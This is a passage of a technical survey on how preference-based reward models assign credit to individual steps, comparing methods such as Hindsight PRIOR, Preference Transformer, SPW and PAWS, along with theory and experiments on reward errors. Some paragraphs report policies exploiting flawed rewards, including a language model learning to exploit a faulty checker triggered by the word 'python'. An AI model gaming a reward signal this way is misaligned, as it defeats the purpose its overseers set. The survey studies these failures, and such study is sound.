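On six Meta-world tasks, Hindsight PRIOR scored 0.66 on average and PEBBLE scored 0.56. The score is the success rate relative to SAC with the true reward, averaged over training, so both faster learning and a better final policy raise it. Hindsight PRIOR's gain over PEBBLE ranged from 0.03 on the door task to 0.18 on sweeping an object into a hole. On three locomotion tasks, Hindsight PRIOR averaged 0.59 and PEBBLE 0.48, although PEBBLE matched it on the four-legged walking task.

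One control replaced the attention weights with equal weights, so that every target was the segment's average predicted reward. It did about as well as PEBBLE or slightly better, but clearly worse than Hindsight PRIOR. Another control gave the reward network information about the environment's dynamics without redistributing reward, and it also did worse than Hindsight PRIOR. The attention weights therefore seem to contain useful information. Shuffling them within each segment would have been a better test, because it keeps their spread and changes only which step gets which weight.

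The evidence for single steps is qualitative. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the world model attended to the point from which the character had jumped towards a rope, which is a sensible choice. But attention maps describe the world model, not the rewards. In the control tasks, a scripted judge supplied the labels, so correlating predicted and true step rewards would have tested the credit assignment directly.

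The scripted judge also raises a problem for the method's premise. A script that adds up all the rewards weights every moment equally, so the gains in these experiments cannot come from matching a judge's attention. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that the states important to the world model may not be important to a given person. For example, a ball rolling across the scene may be very useful for predicting later states but have no bearing on whether the door opens.

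Attention weights can correctly identify the important steps without showing whether those steps were good or bad. Suppose a robot carrying a cube briefly loses its grip and recovers. The true rewards are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 2. The slip is the most useful step for predicting where the cube goes next, so it gets the largest of the attention weights, which are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. If the predicted return is also 2, multiplying it by the weights gives targets of 0.2, 0.2, 1, 0.2 and 0.4. The slip gets the highest target, and the targets have a correlation of −0.79 with the true rewards. Since attention weights are never negative, all the targets in a segment must have the same sign as its predicted return.

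The targets also depend on the offset, which comparisons of equal-length segments cannot determine. Subtracting 0.4 from every predicted reward in this example lowers the return to 0, so all five targets become 0 and the additional loss favours a flat reward. On another segment, the same subtraction could turn positive targets negative.

When Verma and Metcalf made $\lambda$ so large that the squared-error term outweighed the preference loss, the agent learned nothing. This is probably because a reward of zero everywhere minimizes the squared-error term. When the weights add up to 1, the term is zero whenever $\hat r_t = \alpha_t \hat G$, whatever the value of $\hat G$. Attention only divides a return among steps, so the preferences are still needed to determine which segments should have a high return.

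### Weights that are not rewards

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, build unequal attention into the preference formula itself. They replace the sum of rewards with

$$\hat G(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t,$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on all the steps up to $t$ and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment. The weights are positive and add up to 1. A transformer reads the steps in order and produces the rewards, and a further attention layer, which sees the entire segment, produces the weights. Both parts learn from the preference labels alone.

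Some tasks need a reward that depends on history. Kim and colleagues used 300 human comparisons to train the Hopper robot to do double backflips. A reward model given only the current step failed, which makes sense because the same pose in mid-air can belong to the first rotation or the second.

A large weight marks a decisive moment, whether good or bad, while the reward distinguishes good from bad. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, the weight rose sharply both when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. The reward rose as the robot approached the goal and fell after the flip.

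Kim and colleagues drop the weights and use only $\hat r_t$ to train the policy. This can discard credit that the model has learned, because the preference loss depends only on the products $w_t \hat r_t$, not on how each is split between weight and reward. The following two models make the same prediction for a four-step segment.

| | Weights | Rewards | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 |
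| Model B | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.4, 0.4, 2.8, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 |

Both models attribute most of the return to the third step. An agent trained on model B gets a large reward there, while an agent trained on model A gets the same reward at every step. Using the products as rewards would preserve the attribution, but each step's reward would then depend on what happened later in the segment.

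Offline training with Preference Transformer produced good policies. On four maze datasets, their average score was 49, compared with 20 for a reward model that took single steps as input, 24 for an older type of network with memory that weighted steps equally, and 59 for the true reward. On robot-arm tasks, the advantage over the single-step model was only about 2 points. The older network differs from Preference Transformer in both architecture and weighting, so the results don't isolate the effect of the weights. Kim and colleagues also supplied the preference labels themselves. Their evidence about the rewards at individual steps is a pair of curves that look sensible, but in the SARA experiments, rewards from the same kind of model often had almost no correlation with the benchmark's reward.

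### Weights from a demonstration

Preference Transformer has to learn its weights from the same labels that leave the credit open. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take them from an expert demonstration instead. Their method, Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW), finds the demonstrated state-action pair closest to each step of a labelled segment. If $d_t$ is the distance to that pair, the weight of the step is

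$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour steps that resemble the demonstration. Like Preference Transformer, SPW uses the weighted sum of rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, but SPW fixes its weights before reward training begins, so training cannot shift credit from the rewards to the weights.

The ordinary loss changes all the predicted rewards in a segment equally, whereas SPW changes them in proportion to $w_t$. The steps closest to the demonstration get the largest increase when a segment wins and the largest decrease when it loses. Suppose a robot copies the expert for two steps and then drops the object, with distances of 0, 0 and 2. At $\tau = 0.7$, the value that worked best, the weights are 0.486, 0.486 and 0.028. If the segment loses, the two good steps get 97% of the total decrease. Other segments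 may correct this, since good steps should also appear in attempts that win, but the correction depends on the data.

A second difficulty arises if the judge is a script that counts every step equally. A weighted model could match such a judge's choices only by offsetting its own weights, making rewards too small near the demonstration and too large far from it. This would distort the credit when there are many labels, but when there are few, the benefit of directing updates towards expert-like steps may well be greater than the harm from this distortion.

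Gao and colleagues tested SPW with one demonstration and 100 or 200 labels on eight Meta-world tasks. They avoided D4RL, the benchmark used for SARA, because policies can earn high returns on it even with incorrect rewards. With 200 labels, success rates over the eight tasks averaged 69% for SPW, 50% for Preference Transformer and 42% for the same reward network without weights. The largest gains came on hard tasks, such as closing a box, where success rose from 2% to 41%.

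The demonstration alone could not explain these gains, because direct imitation and rewards based only on closeness to the expert both performed poorly on most tasks. Other ways of combining the demonstration with preferences usually did worse than SPW. One, which added artificial comparisons between expert and ordinary behaviour, beat SPW by 68% to 50% on the sweeping task with 100 labels but fell well behind with 200.

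The evidence about single steps is better for SPW than for the previous methods, but still limited. On segments from two tasks, SPW's reward curve followed the true reward closely, while the unweighted model's curve was almost flat. Gao and colleagues also compared histograms of predicted and true rewards. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.48 for SPW and 4.46 for the unweighted model. This measures whether a model predicts the right proportions of high and low rewards, regardless of where they occur, so shuffling the true rewards over the steps would still give a divergence of 0, even though the shuffled rewards would assign no useful credit.

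Another experiment used SPW's weights in Hindsight PRIOR's squared-error term. With 200 labels, this combination had a much lower success rate than SPW on all three tasks.

| Task | No weights | Weights as reward targets | SPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 23% | 37% | 75% |
| Pull handle | 27% | 33% | 59% |
| Turn dial | 44% | 38% | 48% |

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to conflict between the squared-error term and the preference loss. It may also arise because the weights reflect closeness to an expert, which can be a reasonable guide to which rewards to adjust first but a poor estimate of the rewards themselves.

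### Policy updates on whole segments

*PAWS* trains a network $\hat A(s,a)$ on preferences with the usual loss. Following the regret account of Knox and colleagues, the method interprets the output as an advantage. It then trains the policy to imitate recorded segments, giving each segment $\sigma$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_t \hat A(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

With $\eta = 2$, a segment with a summed advantage of −2 counts about seven times as much as one with −6. Every action in a segment has the same weight, so the policy update doesn't depend on how the sum is divided among the steps. On Meta-world, the method sets $\eta$ so that roughly a tenth of the segments effectively determine the update.

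The paper describes the usual mismatch as a distribution shift, because the network is trained on segments but used on steps. That description is a little loose for a network that scores each step separately, since its inputs are single steps in both cases. The labels constrain only the sum of the network's outputs over a segment, while an ordinary policy update uses the individual outputs. Independent errors in those outputs also partly cancel in the sum.

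The key experiment kept the type of advantage network fixed and changed only the policy update. The figures are average success rates over ten Meta-world tasks.

| Labels | Network | Weight per segment | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Single-step network | 51% | 40% |
| 50 | Transformer | 52% | 44% |
| 500 | Single-step network | 78% | 67% |
| 500 | Transformer | 78% | 63% |

In a related test, the transformer was trained on 64-step segments, and then the segments used for the policy update were shortened. The success rate fell from 78% with 64 steps to 76% with 32, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8. The labels and the method of training the advantage network stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the network's values for individual steps were less reliable than their sums.

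The data suited the method, however, because they came from four stages in the training of one policy, from poor to expert. Most actions in a segment were therefore probably of similar quality, so giving them all the same weight loses little. According to the paper, finer weights would be preferable for segments that mix good and bad actions, and single-step weights should do better on data made by adding independent noise to an expert's actions. In the attempt where the robot copies the expert and then drops the object, PAWS would imitate the drop as strongly as the good steps.

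*PAWS* reports how well the trained policy's probabilities for the recorded actions correlate with the expert's across the steps of each segment. The average Spearman correlation was 0.22 with segment updates and 0.05 with step updates, and segment updates scored higher on nine of the ten tasks. This correlation measures the policies, but the advantage network gets no additional information about single steps in either version, so its credit has not improved. At a correlation of 0.22, the policy and the expert also still differ a great deal on which actions are good.

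### Reasons, and penalties for rough rewards

In Nayak and colleagues' off-road navigation experiments, people marked the clip they preferred and their reasons, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", which give information that the choice alone does not. The reward network turns each step's features into an internal description and uses it to predict the step's reward. It also averages these descriptions over the preferred clip and predicts the reasons from the average.

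The reasons therefore apply to whole clips, not to particular time steps. They can still help indirectly. If many people mention clearance, training encourages the network to represent the distance to obstacles, which varies from step to step. But the loss doesn't require the reward to depend on that distance, so the network could predict every reason correctly and still base its rewards on something else.

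The method's penalties on large and abruptly changing rewards add up to

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat r_t^{\,2} + \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t (\hat r_{t+1} - \hat r_t)^2.$$

Nayak and colleagues trained four reward models on about 315 comparisons and added each one to the task's own reward for policy training. The table gives the results at the larger of two weights on the human reward. Three annotators gave the ratings in the last column without knowing which policy they were seeing.

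| Reward model trained on | Reached goal safely | Clearance | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 65.0% | 1.78 | 23% |
| Preferences and reasons | 68.3% | 2.01 | 67% |
| Preferences and penalties | 81.7% | 2.05 | 82% |
| All three | 73.3% | 2.18 | 80% |

The penalties alone gave the best success rate and did as well with the annotators as the full method. At the smaller weight, combining reasons and penalties had a slightly higher success rate, 78.3% to 75.0%. There were few seeds, and the penalties had a weight of only 0.001 in the loss, so repeating the experiment might change the order. These clips have no true human reward for each step, so the experiment can show whether driving improved but not whether credit was assigned more accurately.

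Smoothing can improve credit when the true reward changes slowly. In the earlier example, the errors were independent and the step correlation was 0.32. If the true reward hardly changed over five steps, averaging each prediction with its neighbours in a five-step window would raise the correlation to about 0.60.

Suppose instead that the reward is sparse. A door opens on the last of ten steps, so the true reward is 0 for the first nine steps and 1 on the last. Each prediction below also adds up to 1, so with undiscounted sums they would all lead to the same preference when this trajectory is compared with any given segment.

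| Predicted rewards | Penalty | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nine times, then 1 (the true reward) | 0.21 | 1 |
| 0.2 and −0.2 in turn for eight steps, then 0, then 1 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| An even rise from 0.02 to 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 at every step | 0.010 | undefined |

The jagged curve is more accurate than the even rise because it puts its one large reward on the correct step instead of spreading it over the whole attempt. The even rise looks far better on a plot, however, and resembles the progress of a competent robot. The penalties are 16 times as large for the true rewards as for the even rise. For a fixed return, they are lowest when every step has the same reward. Hindsight PRIOR's control used this uniform division and had little or no advantage over PEBBLE.

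### What the methods cost and assume

The methods differ in what they require from people and in the situations that are likely to defeat them.

| Method | Needs besides comparisons | Favours | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight PRIOR | A world model trained on the agent's experience | Large rewards at steps useful for prediction | The most informative step is a mistake |
| Preference Transformer | A larger network that reads the history | No particular split between weights and rewards | The credit ends up in the weights |
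| SPW | A demonstration and a suitable measure of distance | Larger updates near the demonstration | A failed attempt mostly copies the expert |
| PAWS | Recorded segments that include good behaviour | Equal credit within a segment | A segment mixes good and bad actions |
| Reason-guided model | A list of reasons and labels for them | Small, gradual rewards | The true reward is sparse |

Hindsight PRIOR's world model requires computation but no human time, which makes the method convenient when the agent keeps gathering experience. The demonstrations SPW uses add much more specific information, but someone has to be able to perform the task, and there may be nobody who can demonstrate a double backflip. SPW also needs a distance measure that reflects the task. If the state includes the positions of many irrelevant objects, two nearly identical grasps can be measured as far apart.

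Combining methods has had mixed results. Verma and Metcalf added Hindsight PRIOR to SURF, which creates additional labels from the reward model's own confident predictions, and found no real gain over Hindsight PRIOR alone. Gao and colleagues combined SPW with a method that selects queries by disagreement between reward models, and success rose on two of three tasks. They also combined SPW with LiRE, which learns from ranked lists and replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with a linear one, but the combination did worse than either method alone. They suspect that the linear formula let the weights make the gaps between rewards too large.

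## When errors in step rewards harm the learned policy

Dividing credit more accurately among steps is worthwhile only if the errors this removes would have harmed the policy, and many would not. SAC, which trains the policy in PEBBLE, uses estimates of the discounted sum of the rewards that follow an action, rather than single predicted rewards. Errors in the individual rewards partly cancel in that sum, as they do in the return of a trajectory. But SAC then trains the policy to favour the actions with the highest estimates, which tend to be those that the reward model overrates.

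### Errors in a discounted sum

Take the independent errors from the earlier examples, with a standard deviation of $s = 0.3$, and PEBBLE's discount of $\gamma = 0.99$. Over an endless future, the error in the discounted sum has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.0199}} \approx 2.1.$$

If one policy earns 0.1 more true reward than another at every step, its discounted sum is $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$ higher. Both sums contain errors, so the error in their difference has a standard deviation of 3.0. The worse policy looks better in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons.

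An advantage of 0.1 on a single step is much harder to detect. If two actions differ by 0.1 in true reward and lead to the same state, only the two errors on the current step matter. The better action then gets the higher prediction 59% of the time, as in the earlier comparison of single steps. If the actions lead to different futures of equal value, the errors along those futures also matter, and the figure drops to 51%. An agent trained on these rewards could learn to walk instead of standing still, but it could not learn which of two foot placements uses slightly less energy.

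A trained network makes the same error each time a state recurs, so its errors cancel less. The error in the discounted sum has a standard deviation of 6.7 for a robot that repeats a 20-step gait forever, and 30 for an arm that holds one position, which is three times the lasting advantage of 10.

### Choosing the best-looking option

Suppose an agent has 1,000 options with the same true reward, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s = 0.3$. The largest of the 1,000 errors is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the option with the highest predicted reward has an expected error of $3.24 \times 0.3 = 0.97$.

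If the true rewards also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation between predicted and true rewards is again 0.32. The option with the highest predicted reward is then on average 0.10 better than a random one, while the truly best option is on average 0.32 better. When errors and rewards are normally distributed, an agent that chooses one step at a time achieves a share of the possible improvement equal to the step correlation.

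Selecting the policy with the highest predicted return is less error-prone when the return sums many steps. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good and another earns 0.1 more at every step, which gives it an advantage of 10 in discounted return. If the errors in the discounted sums are independent with a standard deviation of 2.1, the best-looking of the 1,000 appears on average 6.9 better than it is. The truly better policy therefore still ranks first about nine times in ten. It ranks first less often if the search covers more policies or includes some that repeat the same few states.

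*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the same danger for an agent that learns from recorded data. In its example, an option with a low true reward appears only a few times in the data, so its estimated reward can be high by chance, and the agent may choose it over a good option with abundant data. The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimate before comparing the options. An estimate of 0.9 with a margin of 0.6 then ranks below an estimate of 0.5 with a margin of 0.05.

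A policy can learn to exploit a reward error only if it encounters the error during training. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment with language models in which a faulty checker rewarded wrong answers that contained the trigger word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the expected reward, multiplied by how often the model used it before training. These rewards were for whole answers, but a misplaced step reward should likewise do more harm when it raises the expected reward more and when the policy already takes that step often.

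### Learning from trajectory totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, examine how much an agent loses if it sees only the total reward of each recorded trajectory. They fit a step-reward function $\hat r$ to $n$ such totals by least squares. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected true return of a policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return under $\hat r$. If true returns lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

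$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. $C(\pi)$ measures *state-action coverage*. It is the largest ratio, over all steps and state-action pairs, of the probability that $\pi$ visits the pair at that step to the probability that the data-collecting policy does.

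Suppose the data-collecting policy chooses between two actions at random for 20 steps, and both actions always lead to the same next state. A policy that always chooses the first action visits each of its state-action pairs with twice the probability that the data-collecting policy does, so $C(\pi) = 2$. But its complete trajectory is $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as probable as under the data-collecting policy. Most earlier bounds for learning from preferences relied on this ratio of trajectory probabilities, which grows exponentially with the number of steps.

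Step errors, even large ones, leave the optimal policy unchanged if they cancel in the total for every trajectory. The proof relies on states that many trajectories share. What happens after such a state doesn't depend on how the agent reached it, so the same endings can follow different beginnings. If the model overrates one beginning by 3 and gets another right, no ending can make both totals correct. The errors therefore cancel in every total only if all beginnings that lead to a state have the same error and all endings from it have the opposite error. The error accumulated before a state then depends only on that state, so it is a form of potential shaping, which doesn't change the optimal policy.

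This argument fails for behaviour missing from the data. In the reach-and-grasp example, no recorded trajectory contained a withdrawal, so $C(\pi)$ is infinite for a policy that reaches and withdraws, and the bound places no limit on the error. For a method that fits the reward first and then trains a policy on it, the guarantee requires good coverage of every policy that training might produce. With pessimism, which here means fitting a separate reward function for each candidate policy, good coverage of the optimal policy is enough. Rewards that depend on the entire history, as in Preference Transformer and SARA, also lose much of the benefit, because few trajectories share a history.

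Jia and colleagues extend the result to Bradley-Terry preferences, where the bound gains a factor of $V e^{2V}$ if returns range from 0 to $V$. Increasing $V$ from 2 to 5 multiplies the bound by about 1,000, so keeping it constant takes about a million times as many labels. They attribute the exponential factor to the Bradley-Terry model, not to their proof. The factor reflects the fact, noted earlier, that a judge who almost never errs reveals little about the size of a difference. The bound describes the worst case and doesn't predict how many labels PEBBLE needs on a particular task.

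Jia and colleagues conclude that if feedback on single steps works better in practice, this is more likely due to the algorithms than to a lack of information in the totals. That conclusion holds only where coverage is good, and it ignores factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps, $H$. Doubling $H$ multiplies their bound by 2.8, and offsetting that would take eight times as much data.

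### Exploring with only outcomes

PEBBLE's agent collects its own data, so it doesn't begin with a dataset that covers the good policies. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that explores and learns only the total reward of each attempt. Apart from logarithmic factors and the complexity of the candidate functions, their algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return after a number of attempts proportional to

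$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

$C_{\text{cov}}$ is the environment's *coverability*, which measures how well the best single data distribution at each step could cover all candidate policies. The guarantee assumes that the candidate functions can represent the true rewards and values. In environments with random transitions, they must also represent the intermediate results of the value calculation. A similar guarantee holds for preferences.

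The algorithm chooses a reward function and a value function together, favouring pairs that fit the recorded totals and predict a high return. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward first and exploring afterwards can fail because the agent may get stuck in behaviour that provides no useful information. In the worst case, no number of attempts is enough.

PEBBLE also fits its reward model first. If the model predicts too little reward near the door handle, the agent may avoid that area, the judge may never see a segment from there, and the error may persist. PEBBLE's initial exploration and the randomness of its actions reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

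Learning from totals can also take far more attempts than learning from step rewards, even with the best algorithm. Chen and colleagues construct a class of two-step tasks whose rewards depend on $d$ features. With step rewards, existing algorithms need roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. With only totals, any algorithm that reliably finds a good policy needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with $d$.

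In a simpler example, the first step's reward rises as the agent's choice gets closer to the best one, while the second step's reward falls by the same amount except very near the best choice. An agent that sees both rewards can use the first to move toward the best choice, but the two cancel in the total, so an agent that sees only the total gets the same number almost everywhere and has to search without guidance. The lower bound is compatible with the earlier guarantee because coverability can be very large when there are many possible actions.

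### Accurate rankings and poor policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show what can happen when a policy moves outside the reward model's training data. They produced trajectories by adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy, then used a script to label 52,326 pairs according to the true reward. They trained policies on the resulting reward models in three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

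| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Policy training found behaviour with a high learned reward, but the learned reward was wrong. In the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward had a predicted return of 45.0, while the far more successful policy trained on the true reward had a predicted return of only 3.4. The worse policy also had the higher predicted return in the other two tasks.

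The feeding task has the clearest explanation. In most of the data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to use the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. In a simplified version, let $x$ be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth in centimetres, with a true reward of $-|x|$. A model that predicts $-x$ is exactly right whenever the spoon is in front of the mouth, so its step correlation within those trajectories is 1. But if the spoon moves to 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is −20 and the prediction is +20. The agent therefore learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

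In the reaching task, the model correctly ranked an arm that folded up below one that reached the target, but it gave a high return to an arm that folded up and spun rapidly. Removing joint angles and velocities, which were irrelevant to the true reward, from the model's input greatly improved the policy but only slightly improved accuracy on unseen pairs. Across their experiments, Tien and colleagues found no strong relation between this accuracy and policy performance, and some models with more than 99% accuracy produced poor policies.

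These results depend on training the reward model once, on a fixed set of trajectories. In PEBBLE's loop, the judge would probably soon see the spinning arm and prefer other behaviour, giving the model a chance to correct the error. Tien and colleagues recommend broader data and repeated feedback for this reason. Their experiments are evidence against trusting a frozen reward model just because it is accurate on familiar behaviour. A step correlation computed on that behaviour could be equally misleading.

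### Correct order, wrong sign

A reward model can also fail on familiar states that it ranks correctly. Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, trained PEBBLE's reward model on an 8-by-8 grid where the agent must get from the top left corner to the bottom right. The true reward is the negative of the distance to the goal. After 40 comparisons of 8-step segments, the learned rewards correctly increased towards the goal but were positive everywhere.

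This is the offset problem that Knox and colleagues described, where an agent can collect more reward by delaying because reaching the goal stops the rewards. Suppose the predicted reward is 0.90 in the cell next to the goal and 0.85 in the cell before it. An agent next to the goal can finish and receive 0.90, or move back and forth between the two cells forever. The table compares these choices with $\gamma = 0.99$, before and after subtracting 1 from every reward.

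| Rewards in the two cells | Return for finishing | Return for moving back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.85 | 0.90 | 87.5 |
| −0.10 and −0.15 | −0.10 | −12.5 |

A constant offset changes neither the correlation with the true reward nor comparisons of 8-step segments, so these measures cannot distinguish the two reward functions. Comparing the predicted return of finishing with that of waiting would reveal the problem directly.

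Verma and Metcalf then forced all the predicted rewards to lie between −1 and 0. PEBBLE learned the optimal policy, even though the structure of its rewards was still poor. The distance between the learned and true rewards, based on the correlation of episode returns, was 0.82. That corresponds to a correlation of about −0.34 if the distance uses the same conversion as EPIC. When every move is penalized, the agent has a reason to finish even if the model gets the relative penalties wrong, unless the penalty in some cell is small enough to make waiting there worthwhile. The experiment was small and preliminary, but it shows that learning a good policy doesn't always require a better correlation with the true rewards.

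### Good policies from wrong rewards

In offline learning, a policy can do well even when it is trained on rewards that contain no information. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in recorded datasets with zero or with the dataset's average reward. They then trained policies with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that seem better. The table shows the policies' performance in the benchmark's units, averaged over three seeds.

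| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 623 | 616 | 587 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Maze, medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

With a reward of zero everywhere, AWR copies the behaviour in the data, which works if that behaviour already suits the task. The maze data consist of trips between random locations, so copying them doesn't take the agent to the required goal. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend testing reward learning on varied data, or on data recorded for other tasks.

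Different rewards can lead to similar scores because the algorithm learns poorly from all of them, rather than because the data are good enough to make the reward unnecessary. This may have happened on HalfCheetah, where AWR did much worse with expert data than with medium data, even with the true reward.

Imitation also can't explain policies that outperform the recorded behaviour. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, using the true reward, zero rewards, random rewards and the negative of the true reward. On several Hopper datasets, policies trained on the three wrong rewards did considerably better than both the policy that collected the data and direct imitation. A few outperformed policies trained on the true reward.

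Their explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. A recording ends when the Hopper robot falls, so longer recordings tend to show better hopping. Suppose a pessimistic algorithm assumes a reward of −1 for each step after a recording ends. With a reward of zero everywhere in the data and $\gamma = 0.99$, a recording that stops after 50 steps has a return of $-100 \times 0.99^{50} = -61$, while one that lasts 500 steps has a return of −0.7. The algorithm therefore learns to stay upright without any reward for doing so. Li and colleagues call this tendency to remain within the recorded data a *survival instinct*.

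For the experiments with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues edited the Hopper and Walker data to remove the transitions that marked a fall. This helps produce the effect, because an algorithm trained with those transitions would value the steps after a fall at zero instead of giving them a pessimistic estimate.

The effect was weaker when the data offered many ways to survive. On the more varied medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker, wrong rewards generally led to worse policies than the true reward did. All HalfCheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate their quality. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, performance fell as the rewards became less like the true ones. Varied data therefore make correct step rewards easier to learn, but also make the policy more dependent on those rewards.

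SARA found that Preference Transformer produced good Hopper policies with rewards almost uncorrelated with the benchmark's. A plausible explanation is that the SARA experiments used IQL, which Li and colleagues found could sometimes perform well with wrong rewards. To measure how much a dataset favours good policies regardless of reward, Li and colleagues train policies on zero, random and negated rewards, then divide the best achievable return by the gap between it and the worst of these policies' returns. If the best return is 100 and the worst policy earns 80, the score is $100/20 = 5$.

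Later studies include such checks in their experiments. *TROFI* (2025), which learns rewards from ranked trajectories, includes policies trained on constant and random rewards. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports reference scores for the true reward and for zero rewards for every task. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Meta-world datasets on which random and constant rewards don't work. Li and colleagues had found that wrong rewards often worked on Meta-world data they generated themselves, so researchers need to check each dataset, not just each benchmark.

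Language models can also improve with wrong rewards, though for different reasons. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) discusses experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math models improved on mathematics benchmarks after training with random or incorrect rewards. One suspected cause is that the models had memorised some of the test material. The effect is disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites other experiments in which random rewards brought no consistent improvement and sometimes made reasoning worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the result depended on how far the model's original training had progressed. Early versions of one model barely improved even with correct rewards, while some later versions reached high accuracy with random ones. The proposed explanation is that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

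## Step-level credit in reward models for language models

When a language model writes an answer, the state is the question and the text written so far. The action is the next token (a word or part of a word), reasoning step (such as one paragraph of a solution), or tool call (such as a web search). The label usually applies to the whole answer. For example, it may record that a person preferred the answer to another one, or that a program found that the final number matched the reference.

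Unlike reward models for robot control, a standard reward model for language gives the finished answer a single score, so it has no step rewards to check. Researchers have found several ways to get step scores, but these estimate different things.

A language model also has no unique set of true step rewards to compare the predicted ones with. The guarantees for learning from trajectory totals depend on being able to reach the same state in many ways, as a robot can. A language model's state is the entire text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Even if we knew the exact reward of every possible answer, we could divide it among the steps in infinitely many ways, which differ only by potential shaping.

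### Scores for unfinished answers

The simplest method is to score the answer's *prefix*, the part written so far, after each step. A model trained only on finished answers may give prefixes meaningless scores. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, avoided this problem by training on prefixes. After every step of a sampled solution, their model predicts whether the final answer will be right. All the steps in one solution have the same label, but across many solutions some prefixes lead to right answers more often than others. The score therefore estimates the chance of eventual success, called a value in reinforcement learning.

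The difference between two successive prefix scores estimates how much the latest step changed the chance of success, so it resembles an advantage. If the scores after four steps are 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, the third step lowered the estimated chance by 0.5 and the fourth left it unchanged, so the difference shows the fourth step as harmless despite its low prefix score.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, derive step scores from the probabilities of two language models. One is a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training adjusts the other, $\pi_\theta$, to make right answers more probable and wrong ones less probable relative to the reference. The reward of an answer $y$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, times a constant $\beta$. Since the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, this reward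 is a sum over tokens:

$$r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_i \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}.$$

A step's *implicit process reward* is the sum of the terms for its tokens. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, a token with probability 0.3 under the trained model and 0.1 under the reference model contributes $0.05 \ln 3 = 0.055$.

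Adding all the terms up to step $t$ gives a prefix score $q_t$, which satisfies

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\big],$$

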